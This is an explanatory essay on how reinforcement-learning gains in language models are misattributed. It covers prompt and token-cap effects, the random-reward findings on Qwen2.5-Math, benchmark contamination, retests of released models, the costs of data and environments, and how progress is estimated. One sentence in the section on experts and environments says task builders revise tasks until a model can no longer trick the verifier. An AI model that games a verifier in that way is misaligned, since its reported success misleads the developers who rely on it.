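Published starting scores for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, show how much formatting can matter. The score is 4.8% in a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 41.6% in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), and 64.6% in Hochlehnert and colleagues. These studies use different prompts and different programs to read the answers. Gupta and Joshi note that how the final answer is extracted can by itself shift scores on this kind of problem by up to 10 points. A method that starts from 4.8% could gain tens of points by teaching the model to put its answer where the program reads it.

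Large gains in the first few dozen updates, from a starting score well below what others report, are a sign that part of the improvement comes from learning the answer format. The check is to test the untrained model with several prompts, and with none, and to measure the gain from its best score. Training with a reward for format alone, as in Chaudhry's control runs, shows how much of the remaining gain comes from format.

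Token caps cause a similar problem, because a verifier usually marks a cut-off answer as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower caps hurt most on problems that need long solutions, and that the original tests of recent models used caps from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A shared cap can penalise the recipe with longer answers, as happened to GRPO in Chaudhry's comparison. Researchers can catch this by reporting the share of answers that hit the cap and repeating the test with a higher cap.

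The length limit during training also matters. DAPO's step-by-step table attributes a 6-point gain to ignoring answers that hit the limit. According to Gupta and Joshi, this masking helps when the limit is short but not when it is long, so a developer with a higher limit might gain much less from the same step.

### Random rewards on Qwen

A dispute that began in June 2025 centres on the other two causes, contamination and dependence on one model family. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with GRPO for 300 updates. They kept the prompts and settings the same and changed only what the model was rewarded for. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

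| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A label that the team knew to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Anyone who had tested a new reward only on this model would probably have seen a large improvement and attributed it to the reward.

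The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. The performance of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models stayed flat or fell with the uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues also trained ten models with two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both methods worked on Qwen models but often did not help the others.

Training made the model write code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. It got 61% of those problems right, against 28% of the ones it answered in prose. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the gain in accuracy came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

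Much of this gain was available without any training. Shao and colleagues raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% by making it begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python. The team later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a prompt with no useful content improved on the default prompt by 19.4%.

### Clipping, contamination or a strong model

Researchers have offered three main explanations: the update rule, test questions in the pretraining text, and the base model's general ability.

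Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the explanation for the effect of random rewards. GRPO can make several updates on one batch of answers, and clipping stops a token's probability from rising more than a set fraction above its starting value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often on average, but the limit keeps these changes from fully canceling. The team argued that the remaining change strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math was writing code.

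Shao and colleagues' test of whether clipping caused the gains was only partly convincing. Code use and scores rose with clipping and did not rise over 650 updates without it. But when they repeated the runs without clipping using other seeds, some improved and some got worse. The revised version of their paper, from February 2026, nevertheless names clipping as the cause, which the first version had offered as a hypothesis. It adds that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

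Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that with random rewards, some simpler reinforcement learning methods leave a model's score roughly unchanged, while PPO and GRPO can raise or lower it substantially. On a toy choice problem unrelated to language, GRPO drifted towards the options that the starting model already favoured. These results support the view that the update rule matters, but not that random rewards reliably help.

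Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, concluded that clipping was not the source of the gain. They derived a limit on how much it can bias the updates and concluded that it carries no useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping mainly makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't guarantee better answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the contamination account in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the full question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any of the problems. On this account, random rewards help the model recall answers already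 in its training data.

Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They also found that Qwen's official chat template lowers the scores of its base models, which were never trained on it. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the template and returning to the score it had without one.

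In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a model that Shao and colleagues had trained with uninformative rewards. Training had made it better at predicting MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the questions, which fits recall better than reasoning. Yan, Li and colleagues traced the effect to a few middle layers and could raise or lower it by scaling particular neurons. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, also showed signs of contamination, but Llama and OLMo did not.

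Yan and colleagues chose MATH-500 and MinervaMath, a set of 272 problems, because scores on both moved the most under uninformative rewards. When Wu and colleagues cut off the MinervaMath problems at 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of them (0.37%). The model may have memorized some of the answers in another form, but it doesn't seem to have memorized the questions, so recall is a weaker explanation for its gain on MinervaMath.

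Chen and colleagues favour the third account, in which the model's strength matters. If a model already gets most problems right, random rewards seldom reinforce a wrong answer, so they do less harm. The team reported similar gains on Llama models and on QwQ, a reasoning model, and concluded that contamination can't be the whole cause. Shao and colleagues had already objected to a simple form of this argument, pointing out that when a fair coin decides the rewards, GRPO penalises as many answers as it rewards, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too.

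Wu and colleagues argued that a strong model should also benefit on their new arithmetic problems, but it didn't. Their argument depends on strength in competition mathematics carrying over to long calculations, where Qwen's accuracy fell steadily as they added steps. *Mirage or Method?* links these surprising results to how often the pretrained model can already solve the particular task within several attempts. If so, a model could be strong on MATH-500 and weak on long sums, and both sets of results could be right.

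### The same answers and the same coin tosses

The newest reply tests the effect of earlier training more directly. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used two saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. One was from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other had read 5 billion more tokens, from the curated, task-focused mixture that OLMo's developers used for mid-training. The researchers had each version write answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, attached random rewards, and trained both versions on both sets of answers. Within each set, the two models learned from exactly the same text and the same coin tosses. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, over 16 runs per row:

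| Version that wrote the answers | Version that trained on them | Before | Best run | Mean gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The mid-training version gained more from either set of answers. Clipping and answer quality can't explain this alone, since both models were trained with the same method on the same material. Contamination is also a poor explanation because the researchers generated the problems, though the mid-training mixture may have taught the same kind of arithmetic.

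A few runs account for most of the mean gains, however. In the second row, the sixteen runs gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run gained 66.5, which means the other fifteen averaged about 0.4. In a separate experiment on the mid-training version, random rewards raised the score by 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve versions saved during mid-training, the mean effect ranged from -11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 in only three. Mao and colleagues often plot the best run, but choosing it requires the correct answers, which training with random rewards is not supposed to need.

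Researchers still disagree about how these causes combine and whether random rewards help outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues found no gains for Llama or OLMo, while Chen and colleagues report gains on Llama and Mao and colleagues on some versions of OLMo. Differences in models, tests and seeds could explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has compared all the explanations on the same models and clean tests. Chaudhry's single run with coin-toss rewards, on a newer Qwen model and generated problems, made the model much worse.

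### How large the random-reward gain was

The 21.4-point gain with random rewards is in doubt. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, almost 15 points above the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues started from. After training, Shao's models scored about 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones, so the gains over 64.3% are only 6.5 and 14.2 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this criticism of several claimed gains from reinforcement learning, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a better prompt.

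A LessWrong commenter on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM...* pointed out that the subtraction mixes scores from two evaluation setups. A better setup might also add 15 points to the trained models' scores, which would leave the gains unchanged. The critics agreed that retesting every model in one setup would be ideal.

The 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards doesn't depend on the starting score, provided that both trained models took the same test. The gap is therefore a better measure of what the correct answers contributed than either gain alone, at least on this contaminated benchmark. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards did clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

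### A gain that belongs to the pretraining data

In all three accounts, much of the gain comes from what the model had learned before reinforcement learning began, whether that was a habit of writing code, the text of the test, or general skill in mathematics. A reader of an ablation table would attribute that gain to the reinforcement learning method, because only the method changed between the two rows. A crossed design on one base model leads to the same mistake, because every cell shares the same pretraining data.

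In the running example, the new method alone raised the score from 40% to 45%. If the same method reached 44% with random (coin-toss) rewards, a competitor with a different base model should expect to gain much less than 5 points by copying it. The most direct check is to repeat the comparison on a second model family with different pretraining data. A run with random rewards is less direct but takes less compute. A gain from random rewards, or no gain on the second family, would not mean that correct rewards are worthless. In Mao's experiments, the version from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points on synthetic arithmetic with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones.

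A strong base model can also hide the value of better data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the training questions, against 75.9% with none flipped. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped. A developer who had compared verifiers only on the Qwen model would have concluded that verifier quality hardly matters.

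### What survived a retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested released models in April 2025 under one setup, with ten passes over the AIME tests and three over MATH-500. They tuned the sampling settings for each model separately. They did not retrain anything, so the results cover the luck of the test but not that of the training run. These are some of their scores, in percent:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
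|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, before further training | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| With Open-RS2's reinforcement learning | 84.1 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| With DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before further training | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| With SimpleRL-Zoo's reinforcement learning | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| With Oat-Zero's reinforcement learning | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
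| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

The retest confirmed very little of the reported improvement in models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's traces. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10–15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the nine versions of the 1.5B model that others had trained further with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. Two of the nine were trained to give shorter answers rather than better ones, so their flat scores are expected.

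Gains over plain base models held up much better. Three reinforcement learning recipes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, close to the 14.2 points that remain of Shao's gain from correct rewards after the change of baseline. Qwen's instruction-tuned version still scored higher on that test. Hochlehnert and colleagues name one exception, Open Reasoner Zero, which they say beat the instruction-tuned model by large margins on every benchmark. In their table it did so on five of the six, but on Minerva it scored 31.6% and the instruction-tuned model scored 34.9%.

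Oat-Zero gained 7 points on AIME 2024 but none on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such differences to overfitting during reinforcement learning. Memorization of the 2024 questions may also explain the gap. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B truncated AIME problems, it completed 20% of those from 2024 and none from 2025.

They also conclude that fine-tuning on traces generalises better than reinforcement learning, but this may itself be a false attribution. The fine-tuned models learned from the traces of larger reasoning models and started from Qwen's instruction-tuned version. The reinforcement learning recipes that started from plain base models had neither advantage. The rest started from a model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's traces, so their gains exclude what it had learned from those traces. OpenThinker scored 88.3% on MATH-500, against 77.1% for the model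 it started from, which shows that the traces were good but not which training method would have made better use of the same data.

### Reading an ablation table

1. Compare the starting score with what others report for the same model on the same test. If it is lower, count the gain from the higher score as well.
2. Find out how many settings the researchers tried for each row, and on which problems they chose them.
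3. Look for the number of training runs and the spread between them. For a small test, convert the gain into questions.
4. Check the token cap, and the share of answers that hit it in each row.
5. Look for a control that leaves out the claimed cause, such as a random reward, a reward for format alone, or a better prompt for the untrained model.
6. Check whether the test questions are newer than the base model or come from a generator.
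7. See whether the gain appears on a base model from another family.

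## Counting what the data cost

A gain can hold up on a second model family, across ten seeds and on a clean test, and still look cheaper than it was. A compute multiplier compares only the training compute of two recipes. If a developer raises its score by paying experts $5 million for new tasks, the multiplier leaves out that money and the improvement looks free. A forecaster who extends the trend then assumes, usually without saying so, that someone will keep paying for new data.

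### A residual with an input missing

Economists had this problem long before AI researchers did. Growth accounting, in the form that Robert Solow gave it in 1957, subtracts the growth of measured inputs from the growth of output:

residual = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

Each share is the fraction of income that goes to that input. Suppose output grows by 4% in a year, hours worked by 1% and capital by 3%, and labour receives 70% of income. The inputs explain 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 points of growth and leave a residual of 2.4.

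Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in 1967 that measuring the inputs better removes much of the residual. An hour of an engineer's work is a larger input than an hour of unskilled work, so they weighted different kinds of labour and capital by what each one earns. If better training made effective labour in the example grow by 2% instead of 1%, the inputs would account for 2.3 points and the residual would fall to 1.7.

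Software progress is a residual, the improvement left over after accounting for training compute, which is the only input measured. Counting developers' spending on data as another input should shrink this residual, just as counting education shrinks Solow's residual in economic growth.

The analogy is weaker for prices. Weighting an input by its price makes sense if buyers pay roughly what the input adds, but the market for training data doesn't work that way. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. Two founders independently told them that a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment, although the model learns the same things from it under either contract. Some developers don't have to buy at all. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for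 Science* that Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, while its rivals pay for copies of such programs. Costs therefore measure what a developer gave up for a gain, and the developer still needs a crossed design to learn how much of that gain came from the data.

### Experts and environments

Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025. They and Kourabi and Patel, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, give these prices:

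| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Cloned website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its verifier | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

One cloned application can support hundreds of tasks, so the environment may add little to the cost of each. A $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 cloned application adds $1,500. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought hundreds of cloned websites to develop ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, even 900 would cost $18 million. Most of a billion-dollar budget must therefore go to other things, probably tasks, verifiers and copies of more complicated software.

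Much of the cost of a good task is the cost of checking it. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered it fairly easy to find experts but much harder to manage them and control the quality of their work. Builders have to revise a task many times before a model can no longer trick the verifier. A task that no model solves may also be impossible, so someone may have to pay another expert to solve it without seeing the answer. Spending a lot on data doesn't guarantee much useful data, though, and one researcher complained that many cloned websites are buggy and useless.

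Other costs have no market price. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, and Kourabi and Patel expect the company to get more data for the same money because it won't pay vendors' margins. Cursor, a coding tool company, can draw training tasks from its users' work. An outsider who added up vendor invoices would conclude that both companies had cut their use of data.

A billion dollars is a lot compared with the price of a task but not compared with a compute budget. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A billion dollars is about a quarter of the 2025 figure and a twelfth of the 2026 annual rate. Barber and Denain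 also conclude that compute spending is still much larger than spending on environments. Leaving out data spending therefore probably distorts the estimated cost of progress only moderately for a whole company, but the distortion can be much larger for a single post-training run.

### The teacher's compute

Developers also leave out compute that someone else used. Epoch AI's example of DistilBERT, the small distilled model, shows how much depends on the treatment of the teacher. Let the teacher's training cost 100 units and the student's 3:

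| How the teacher counts | Cost charged to the student | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 | 33-fold |
| Shared among 100 students | 4 | 25-fold |
| Shared among 10 students | 13 | 7.7-fold |
| In full | 103 | None |

If the developer would have trained the teacher anyway, the only compute to add to the student's own training is what the teacher used to produce examples. If the developer trained the teacher only to make the student, the teacher's training counts too, and there is no saving. Even the figure of 33 overstates the saving, because DistilBERT was slightly less capable than its teacher, and training a model directly to that level would probably have taken fewer than 100 units.

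A developer that buys traces from a rival pays for the teacher model's inference but for very little of its training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens priced at $15 per million, 13 million exchanges would have cost $390,000, less than 0.3% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025. An estimate of MiniMax's training compute would exclude both this fee and the money Anthropic spent developing Claude.

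Epoch AI thinks teacher models matter less at the frontier, where there may be no stronger model to learn from. But it sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5, in which case o3's own compute would understate the compute needed to build it. Undisclosed distillation can't explain the whole residual, though, because some studies excluded the distilled models and synthetic data that researchers could identify and still found very fast software progress.

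### Everything before the final run

Estimates of training compute usually cover only the run that produced the released model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of such runs with three companies' total spending on research compute. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from the companies' share-listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of arithmetic operations each model needed, the chips' speed and utilization, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

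| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share is uncertain because its video model, Hailuo, accounts for about 40% of the final-run compute, and the estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. The percentages are also shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of operations is probably smaller.

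If Anthropic's final runs took a similar percentage of its $4.1 billion in 2025, they cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion, less than the amount it discussed spending on environments. The comparison is rough because it applies other companies' percentages to Anthropic, the figures cover different months, and environments are used for experiments as well as final runs. Still, an estimate of a released model's compute cost may leave out a larger amount spent on data.

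The same figures show that new methods cost money too. Developing a better update rule means paying researchers and running experiments, many of which fail. Counting the price of data but not the cost of developing methods makes data look expensive by comparison. Denain and Wu's figures can't be used to correct this, because they don't separate experiments on methods from the compute that generates data.

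### Why a task might be worth thousands of dollars

In August 2025, three people at Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimated how much compute a developer spends on each task it buys. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, multiplied four numbers:

500,000 tokens per attempt × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

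The $2,400 was a forecast for about a year ahead, and it assumed that attempts would become five times longer by then. Attempts at the time averaged around 100,000 tokens, which gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs. The 64 attempts come from DeepSeek-R1's training, and the $15 is what xAI charged customers per million output tokens for Grok 4.

Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because a chip that trains a model can't serve customers at the same time. This makes sense for a company that could sell all its compute, and Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that demand exceeds its supply. The physical cost is much lower. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that margin, $2,400 of compute at customer prices would cost the developer about $360. The calculation also leaves out the compute that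 updates the model after each batch of attempts, and including it would raise the figure.

Erdil and colleagues argue from the $2,400 figure that developers should spend far more on the tasks themselves. They regard data and compute as complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. In their view, a developer that spends $2,400 of compute on a task that cost $100 gets a poor training run and wastes most of the compute. They therefore predicted that spending per task would rise in proportion to compute per task, reaching a few thousand dollars within about a year, and that developers would move away from automatically generated tasks.

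Mechanize sells environments, so it would profit if developers believed this. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but complementarity alone doesn't determine the right ratio of spending on tasks to spending on compute. If a second $100 spent on a task removes most of its faults and the next $1,000 removes few, a developer should stop at a few hundred dollars however much compute it uses. Measuring how fast the benefit of extra spending falls would take experiments, and Erdil and colleagues report none.

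Evidence from the market is mixed. Barber and Denain found that most tasks still cost $200 to $2,000, though their interviews finished before the year ended. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that automated this kind of extraction. It started with 450,000 proposed code changes, used a language model to work out how to install each piece of software, and ran automatic tests to check that each change fixed something. This produced 21,336 usable tasks. Large developers evidently still find cheap tasks useful, at least for coding, where old software comes with its own tests.

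### A fivefold gain that shrinks to 1.8

An invented example shows how much a multiplier can depend on which costs are counted. Suppose two recipes start from the same base model, use the same update rule and reach the same score. The old recipe trains on 5,000 tasks that cost $200 each, and the new one trains on 1,000 carefully made tasks that cost $5,000 each. Each task also uses $2,400 of compute over its life, a figure from Mechanize.

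| | Old recipe | New recipe | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $12.0 million | $2.4 million | 5.0 |
| Tasks | $1.0 million | $5.0 million | 0.2 |
| Total | $13.0 million | $7.4 million | 1.8 |

The new recipe is five times as efficient measured by compute alone, but about 1.8 times as efficient measured by total cost. The remaining factor of about 2.8 comes from buying data to replace compute. That saving isn't free, but it would still be valuable to a developer short of chips.

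The remaining 1.8 means that the developer got more from the expensive tasks than it paid for them. It isn't a gain in method either, since both recipes use the same update rule. Counting costs can shrink a residual, but what is left doesn't necessarily measure algorithmic progress.

The result depends on the price of compute. The new recipe is cheaper in total only if each task uses more than $1,000 of compute. At $2,400 it is clearly cheaper. At $360, the physical cost at Anthropic's margin, the old recipe with its cheap tasks costs $2.8 million and the new one $5.4 million. This supports part of Mechanize's argument, because the case for expensive tasks gets stronger as the compute per task rises. But expensive tasks may also take longer to attempt. If each new task uses twice as much compute, the fivefold saving in compute falls to 2.5-fold, and the total saving at the $2,400 price falls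 to about 1.3-fold.

Measured efficiency also depends on the terms of the purchase. If the $5,000 price was for exclusive use, and the developer could have bought the same tasks for $1,000 each by letting rivals use them too, the new recipe would have cost $3.4 million and looked 3.8 times as efficient as the old one, even though the training was the same.

Now suppose another team keeps the 5,000 old tasks and finds an update rule that needs half the compute. Its recipe costs $7.0 million, a gain of about 1.9-fold, slightly more than the gain from the new data. But if the team spent $4 million on experiments to find the rule, the total is $11.0 million and the gain is only 1.2-fold. Whether the data or the method looks like the better investment therefore depends on whether the total includes the experiments.

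### Data that a developer uses again

Developers usually buy environments once and reuse them for later models, according to Kourabi and Patel. The developer then has to decide how much of the price to charge to each model. It could charge the full price to the first run, spread it over all the runs that use the data, or charge replacement cost, which is what equivalent data would cost today.

The table applies each convention to one training run of each recipe, with $480 of compute per task. The replacement costs are based on the assumption that prices have since fallen to $100 for the old tasks and $2,000 for the new ones, with those prices spread over five runs.

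| Convention | Old recipe | New recipe | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, first run | $3.40 million | $5.48 million | 0.6 |
| Full price, any later run | $2.40 million | $0.48 million | 5.0 |
| Price spread over five runs | $2.60 million | $1.48 million | 1.8 |
| Replacement cost spread over five runs | $2.50 million | $0.88 million | 2.8 |

Charging the full cost of the data to the first run matches when the developer spent the money, but it makes the new recipe look inefficient in that run and extremely efficient in later ones. If the first two runs each produce a released model, a trend drawn through the two would show a large gain in efficiency that comes entirely from how the cost was assigned.

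Spreading the price of the data over several runs avoids the jump, but requires a guess about how long the data will last. With one or two runs, the new recipe costs more than the old one. It breaks even just after the second run, and the gain reaches 3.4-fold after twenty. Tasks become less useful as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so a developer whose models improve rapidly may get fewer than five runs from it. A well-made environment can last longer than its tasks, because the developer can write harder ones for it.

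Developers also use the same purchase in several ways. An environment can be used for reinforcement learning, for testing, or to produce successful attempts that become demonstrations for fine-tuning. Kourabi and Patel report that developers also use logs from old runs in mid-training. There is no rule for dividing the price among these uses.

Replacement cost suits questions about competitors, because a rival starting today would have to pay the full current cost of the data up front, however many runs it plans. Spread cost is usually more informative about a developer's own history, as long as the developer publishes the number of runs it assumed.

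### What the EU counts as training compute

Regulators have had to choose a convention as well. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that used more than 10^25 operations in training is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as risk assessments. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer should estimate the total. For this test, the European Commission counts cumulative compute, including some that never touches the model's weights:

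| Compute used for | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training reward models | No |
| Failed experiments in generating data | No |
| Research that leads to more efficient training techniques | No |

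The Commission's example is a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. By this rule, the compute for Chaudhry's RFT runs would have to include generating every sampled answer, not only the ones kept for training. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as compute that directly contributes to updating the model.

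The rule on private data makes no exception for samples that another company's model produced, although a buyer would seldom know how much compute went into them. Oddly, the exemption for public data means that if two developers generated identical examples with identical compute, the one that published them could leave that compute out. The Commission exempts public data because synthetic text on the open web may be impossible to tell apart from other text.

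These conventions serve a risk threshold and would measure efficiency poorly. For a student model like DistilBERT, the count would include the compute used to train the student and run its teacher, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Payments to experts are excluded because they aren't compute. In the worked example, the post-training count would fall fivefold when the developer switched to expensive tasks, even though both models reached the same score. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, but these exclusions can create far larger differences.

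According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer that replaces compute with purchased data could therefore stay under the threshold and still face the extra duties.

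## Estimating the split from outside the labs, and its effect on forecasts

Most forecasters can't run a crossed grid or add up data spending as a developer can, because the leading companies publish their models' scores but seldom the ablations or data budgets behind them. Outsiders instead work from the released models, small experiments that retrain models with old recipes, or pairs of models that seem similar.

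### A yearly rate from released models

For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI's Anson Ho and his co-authors gathered test results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023. They could use about 231, for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and a score for predicting standard collections of text. They started from a known scaling law:

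L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. They then replaced D with "effective data", which grows with the calendar:

effective data = D × e^(b × (Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 a reference year and b the rate of improvement. Under this formula, a later model behaves as if it had trained on more text than it did. The team treated model size the same way. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of effective model size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The team estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% interval about 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

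Despite its name, effective data reflects gains from better algorithms as well as better data. Filtering text so that the model learns more from each token raises b, and so does a new optimizer that lets the model learn more from the same tokens. The formula contains only a token count and a date, so it can't separate the two effects.

Even the division between effective data and effective model size is unreliable. Suppose effective data doubles every 12 months and effective model size every 28 months. Effective compute then doubles every 1 ÷ (1/12 + 1/28) = 8.4 months, and swapping the two doubling times gives the same result. Ho later reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that most of the measured gain came from data efficiency, but that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this, while the total was much more stable.

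The total also depends on the chosen formula, which gives every developer the same software quality on any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine, and Ho called the criticism potentially devastating. Formulas in which newer designs gain more from extra compute predicted held-out models almost as well as the chosen one.

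Estimates based on benchmarks pick up data gains that a text-prediction score misses, but they vary even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line for each capability level to the models that reached it with the least compute. A weighted average of the lines gives 60-fold a year, while their median gives about 16-fold. The error bars on the estimates that Epoch AI collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. None of these estimates has a separate term for data quality.

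### Rebuilding progress from its parts

Another approach is to measure individual innovations and see whether they add up to the total. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Epoch AI's 8-month halving time implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known changes, measured how the savings grew with compute, and extrapolated to the budgets of 2023:

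| Source of the gain | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Replacing the older LSTM network with the Transformer | 352 |
| Correcting the balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Smaller changes that help about equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All of these together | About 3,360 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 22,000 |
| Unexplained | 6.5 |

Gundlach and colleagues name four possible causes of the remaining factor of 6.5: data selection, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), errors in their extrapolation, and many small uncounted innovations. They ran no experiments on datasets. They estimated from other people's work that data contributed at most 3-fold and tokenizers 1.68-fold, but left both out of the total because the estimates were too uncertain. At those values, the two together would account for a factor of 5 and leave 1.3 unexplained.

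The 6.5 is too unstable to serve as an upper limit on what data contributed. If it were one, data would be a minor cause, since 6.5 is only 19% of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, explained 6,930-fold and left a gap of 3.2, so revising the extrapolation doubled the part that data could account for. If Whitfill's criticism cuts the 22,000 by a factor of ten, as Gundlach and colleagues say it might, the total to explain falls to 2,200, which the known innovations would more than explain.

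The choice of metric matters even more, because both the 22,000 and the 3,360 are based on loss. Better data improves loss only slightly, so it could have raised benchmark scores a lot even if the gap in loss is small. One of the paper's co-authors replied in the same LessWrong discussion that the team doesn't claim data must fill the gap, and that its measure can't capture important innovations such as instruction tuning.

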